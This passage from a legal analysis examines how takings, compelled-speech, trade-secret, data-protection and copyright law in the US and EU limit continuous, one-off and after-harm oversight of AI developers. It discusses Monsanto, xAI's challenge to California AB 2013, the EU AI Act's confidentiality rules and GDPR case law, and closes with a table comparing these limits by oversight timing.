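Even a lawful demand can cost the government money if it destroys a trade secret. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved. Congress changed the confidentiality rules twice, and the Court's answer depended on which rules applied when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

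- Before October 1972, the law made no promise of secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. Publishing that data, or using it to approve a rival's product, could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law said openly how the agency would use and disclose data. Monsanto had no claim for data it chose to submit on those terms.

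Where the government owes a company compensation for disclosure, the company usually can't block the disclosure and has to sue for the money afterwards. The ruling mainly restricts publication and use by competitors. Code is still secret after an official reads it in confidence.

A legislature could therefore announce in advance that developers must show their code to sell a model. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) made it less certain how far this reasoning extends. The Court said that selling raisins is ordinary commerce, so the government can't make farmers give up property in return for permission to do it. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous chemicals. A developer would presumably argue that selling a chatbot is also ordinary commerce, and the government would argue that chatbots are dangerous enough for *Monsanto* to apply.

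Requiring a company to accept a permanent presence on its site may also count as taking its property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It added that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally be lawful, because the government can require access in return for a permit. That should protect resident government inspectors under a licensing system. It is less clear that a state without a licensing system could force a developer to house a private evaluator.

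The risk of a taking is small in a review after harm, because courts can protect secrets with confidentiality orders. The risk is similar for a confidential one-off inspection. Continuous access creates more risk over time, because the overseer accumulates material under whatever confidentiality promise applied when the developer submitted it. If Congress later decided to publish five years of a developer's submissions, the developer would have much the same claim as Monsanto.

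### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it to resist disclosure laws. Courts most readily uphold rules that require companies to state plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in a lawyer's advertisement to prevent deception. Judges still disagree about how far this standard extends beyond advertising.

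California's AB 2013 has become the main test case for AI. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must address twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Developers must publish it before each release or substantial modification, and the law also covers systems released since 2022.

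Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's AI training data law on 29 December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It based its challenge on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the ruling isn't a finding that the law is constitutional.

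xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July, a science group and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in California's support. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year.

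The property argument looks weak for a general summary. Telling the public that a model learned from web pages collected between 2019 and 2025 doesn't reveal how to build it. A precise list of sources might be valuable to a rival, but the statute requires only a summary. xAI's argument is stronger for older systems. It may have gathered some of its data before the governor signed the law in September 2024, and back then it had less reason to expect disclosure. The outcome in *Monsanto* depended on what a company could expect at the time, but California never promised to keep that data of xAI's secret.

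The Ninth Circuit's two free-speech decisions from 2024 have different implications for AI oversight. In one, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that California probably couldn't make social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because the reports would force them to take positions on contested subjects. AB 2013 is easier to defend because it mostly requires facts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments need broad leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

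The other decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned assessments of how online services might harm children. Companies had to write these assessments and give them to the state on request, but they didn't have to publish them. The court still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions about harm. An overseer therefore can't assume that keeping a report private avoids the problem. Reading files that a developer has already written is legally safer than ordering the developer to write a new account of its risks.

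Courts routinely order parties to produce documents and answer questions, so free-speech law rarely hinders review after harm. A demand for existing code, data and test results in a one-off inspection should also survive a free-speech challenge. The dispute is mostly about regular reports, which many forms of continuous oversight need. Requirements to report facts are likely to be lawful, but requirements to give opinions about risk are vulnerable to challenge.

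### Duties to keep secrets

European law generally lets an authority see trade secrets but restricts what it does with them. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Most unpublished code and training methods would qualify. But the directive doesn't affect laws that require companies to disclose secrets to authorities or courts in the public interest, so a developer can't refuse a valid request under the AI Act just by calling its code a trade secret. This exception doesn't cover requests from private auditors who have no statutory right to the information.

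Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep source code and other secrets confidential, request only data strictly necessary for the task, and protect that data against hackers. They must also delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The European Commission applies the same duties to outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models, and can dismiss an expert whose security lapses.

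The deletion rule makes it risky to rely on the regulator to preserve code. If the AI Office examines a model in 2027 and closes the case, it may have to erase its copy of the code before anyone sues in 2029. The developer or a custodian would need a separate duty to keep a copy.

People affected by a decision have a narrower right to information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found that she couldn't afford it. The credit agency cited trade secrets and wouldn't explain the result properly. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data the agency had used and how, and that giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

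If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't bar explanations in every case that involves a trade secret. The ruling would help one of the lender's rejected applicants, since a judge could read material that she can't. But it covers only the lender's decision about her, so she can't use it to inspect the whole model or check how the lender treated other applicants.

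The public has even less access. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* criticises the Commission for presuming since 2024 that its files from cases under the EU's main digital platform laws are confidential unless someone shows an overriding public interest.

The Freedom of Information Act normally requires American agencies to release their records on request, but exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The information qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, though the Court left open whether that assurance is always necessary. Exemption 7 protects some law enforcement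 records, and exemption 8 covers bank examination reports. AI supervisors have no equivalent of exemption 8, so they would have to justify secrecy document by document. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year.

These secrecy rules allow the overseer to use any of the three timings, but some are harder in practice than others. The main obstacle to continuous access is the EU's strict necessity test, because an authority can't easily show that it needs everything all the time. A one-off request for named files fits the test well. A reviewer who investigates after harm has occurred also has a clear purpose, but an earlier inspector may have had to delete the evidence.

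### Keeping and sharing personal data

The lender's training data describe the finances of thousands of real people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows the lender to hold such data only for a specific purpose. The lender can keep only what that purpose requires and must delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs them. A possible future request from an overseer is a weak reason to keep them.

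Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customer data into a test database to deal with a server fault and left the copy in place for more than a year, until an ethical hacker got in. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that making such a copy could be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but that keeping it after the testing had finished was not allowed. A developer that kept every training dataset indefinitely for audit would invite the same objection.

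The GDPR also offers several ways to keep evidence lawfully:

- A company can keep data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU or national law. A Californian retention rule wouldn't count.
- It can refuse a request to erase data that it needs for a legal claim, or "restrict" the data, which means storing them without using them for anything else.
- Without a specific legal duty, it can rely on its legitimate interests if the interests of the people in the data don't outweigh them.

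A statute that required developers to keep training data for, say, five years in a separate store would remove most of the uncertainty. Lawmakers would still have to justify the period and deal with the AI Act's rule on sensitive data. The Act lets developers use facts such as a person's religion to find and correct bias in some circumstances, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A later reviewer might read that a lender tested for religious bias but be unable to repeat the test.

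Removing names can reduce the risk but seldom makes loan records anonymous, because someone's postcode, age and income may be enough to identify them. Model weights might count as personal data too. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority said large language models don't store personal data, but later that year the European Data Protection Board said this depends on the model. If the board is right, a duty to keep old checkpoints also needs a justification under privacy law.

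Overseers need a legal basis of their own, usually a public task set by law. The GDPR's introductory notes say that authorities' requests for data should be "in writing, reasoned and occasional" and shouldn't cover a whole filing system. In a 2022 case, Latvia's tax authority asked an online marketplace to send it data about car advertisements every month, with no end date. The EU's Court of Justice didn't rule out repeated requests, but said the authority could collect only what it needed, for no longer than strictly necessary.

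The GDPR also limits what a foreign overseer can obtain. Under Article 48, a US court's order doesn't by itself justify sending Europeans' personal data to America. The company needs an international agreement or another legal ground, such as the exception for transfers necessary for a legal claim. The overseer can avoid most of this problem by running its queries on a European server and receiving only the totals.

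Data protection law may require a company to delete relevant data before an overseer asks for them, but once a lawsuit is likely, the company has good grounds to keep them. A one-off inspection on site, with a sample of records, is usually easy to justify, unlike a permanent feed of raw personal data. Regular totals by postcode or sex raise far fewer objections than a raw feed.

### Copyright in the evidence

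A training dataset may contain millions of copyrighted works, and each copy made for an overseer needs permission or a legal exception. The EU allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, but they may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Training a model arguably falls within that exception, but storing the dataset for a regulator after training is harder to justify under it. A more generous rule lets research organisations keep copies to verify their results.

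EU law also lets member states allow copying for administrative and judicial proceedings. Where a country has adopted this exception, it would cover most inspections and lawsuits, but probably not an archive that a developer builds before any proceeding exists. In the United States, courts would usually treat copying evidence for a lawsuit as fair use. The argument for fair use is weaker when the copying is for a private auditor, though an audit that searches for a few titles does little to replace sales of the books.

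Copyright remedies can also destroy evidence. A US court that finds infringement can order the infringing copies destroyed. If those copies are the only record of what a model was trained on, the court could instead keep them under seal until other cases finish.

Copyright seldom prevents inspection on the developer's own machines, since the overseer can search the existing copy. It is more of an obstacle to continuous access that sends copies to an outside archive. When overseers review code and data after harm has occurred, the copyright exceptions for legal proceedings are fairly secure, but nobody has settled how long a developer may keep copyrighted works before such a review.

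### The limits compared by timing

"Settled" in this table means a statute or a line of court decisions gives a fairly clear answer. "Disputed" means lawyers have serious arguments on both sides.

| Constraint | Continuous access | One-off inspection | Review after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade clauses (foreign code) | Disputed; permanent access is hard to fit into the exceptions | Disputed before release; safer for a named product already on sale | Largely settled for courts; less clear under the CPTPP |
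| US search limits | Disputed; narrow reports are safer than open access to code | Settled that most firms need a chance of prior review | Settled; subpoenas and warrants are available |
| US property in secrets | Disputed if the rules change after submission | Largely settled if the overseer keeps the secret | Largely settled; courts can seal evidence |
| US compelled speech | Disputed, especially for opinions about risk; AB 2013 is on appeal | Largely settled for existing files | Settled for ordinary evidence |
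| EU secrecy rules | Disputed how much is "strictly necessary" | Settled that secrecy alone can't defeat a valid request | Settled that a court can see secrets; copies may be gone |
| US freedom-of-information law | Disputed, document by document | Exemption 4 protects most secrets | The same, with extra protection for some investigation files |
| EU personal data | Settled that requests need limits; disputed how much a feed may include | Largely settled for necessary, targeted requests | Settled for legal claims; disputed how long to keep data beforehand |
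| Copyright | Disputed for outside archives | Largely settled for searches on site | Largely settled during proceedings; disputed for earlier storage |
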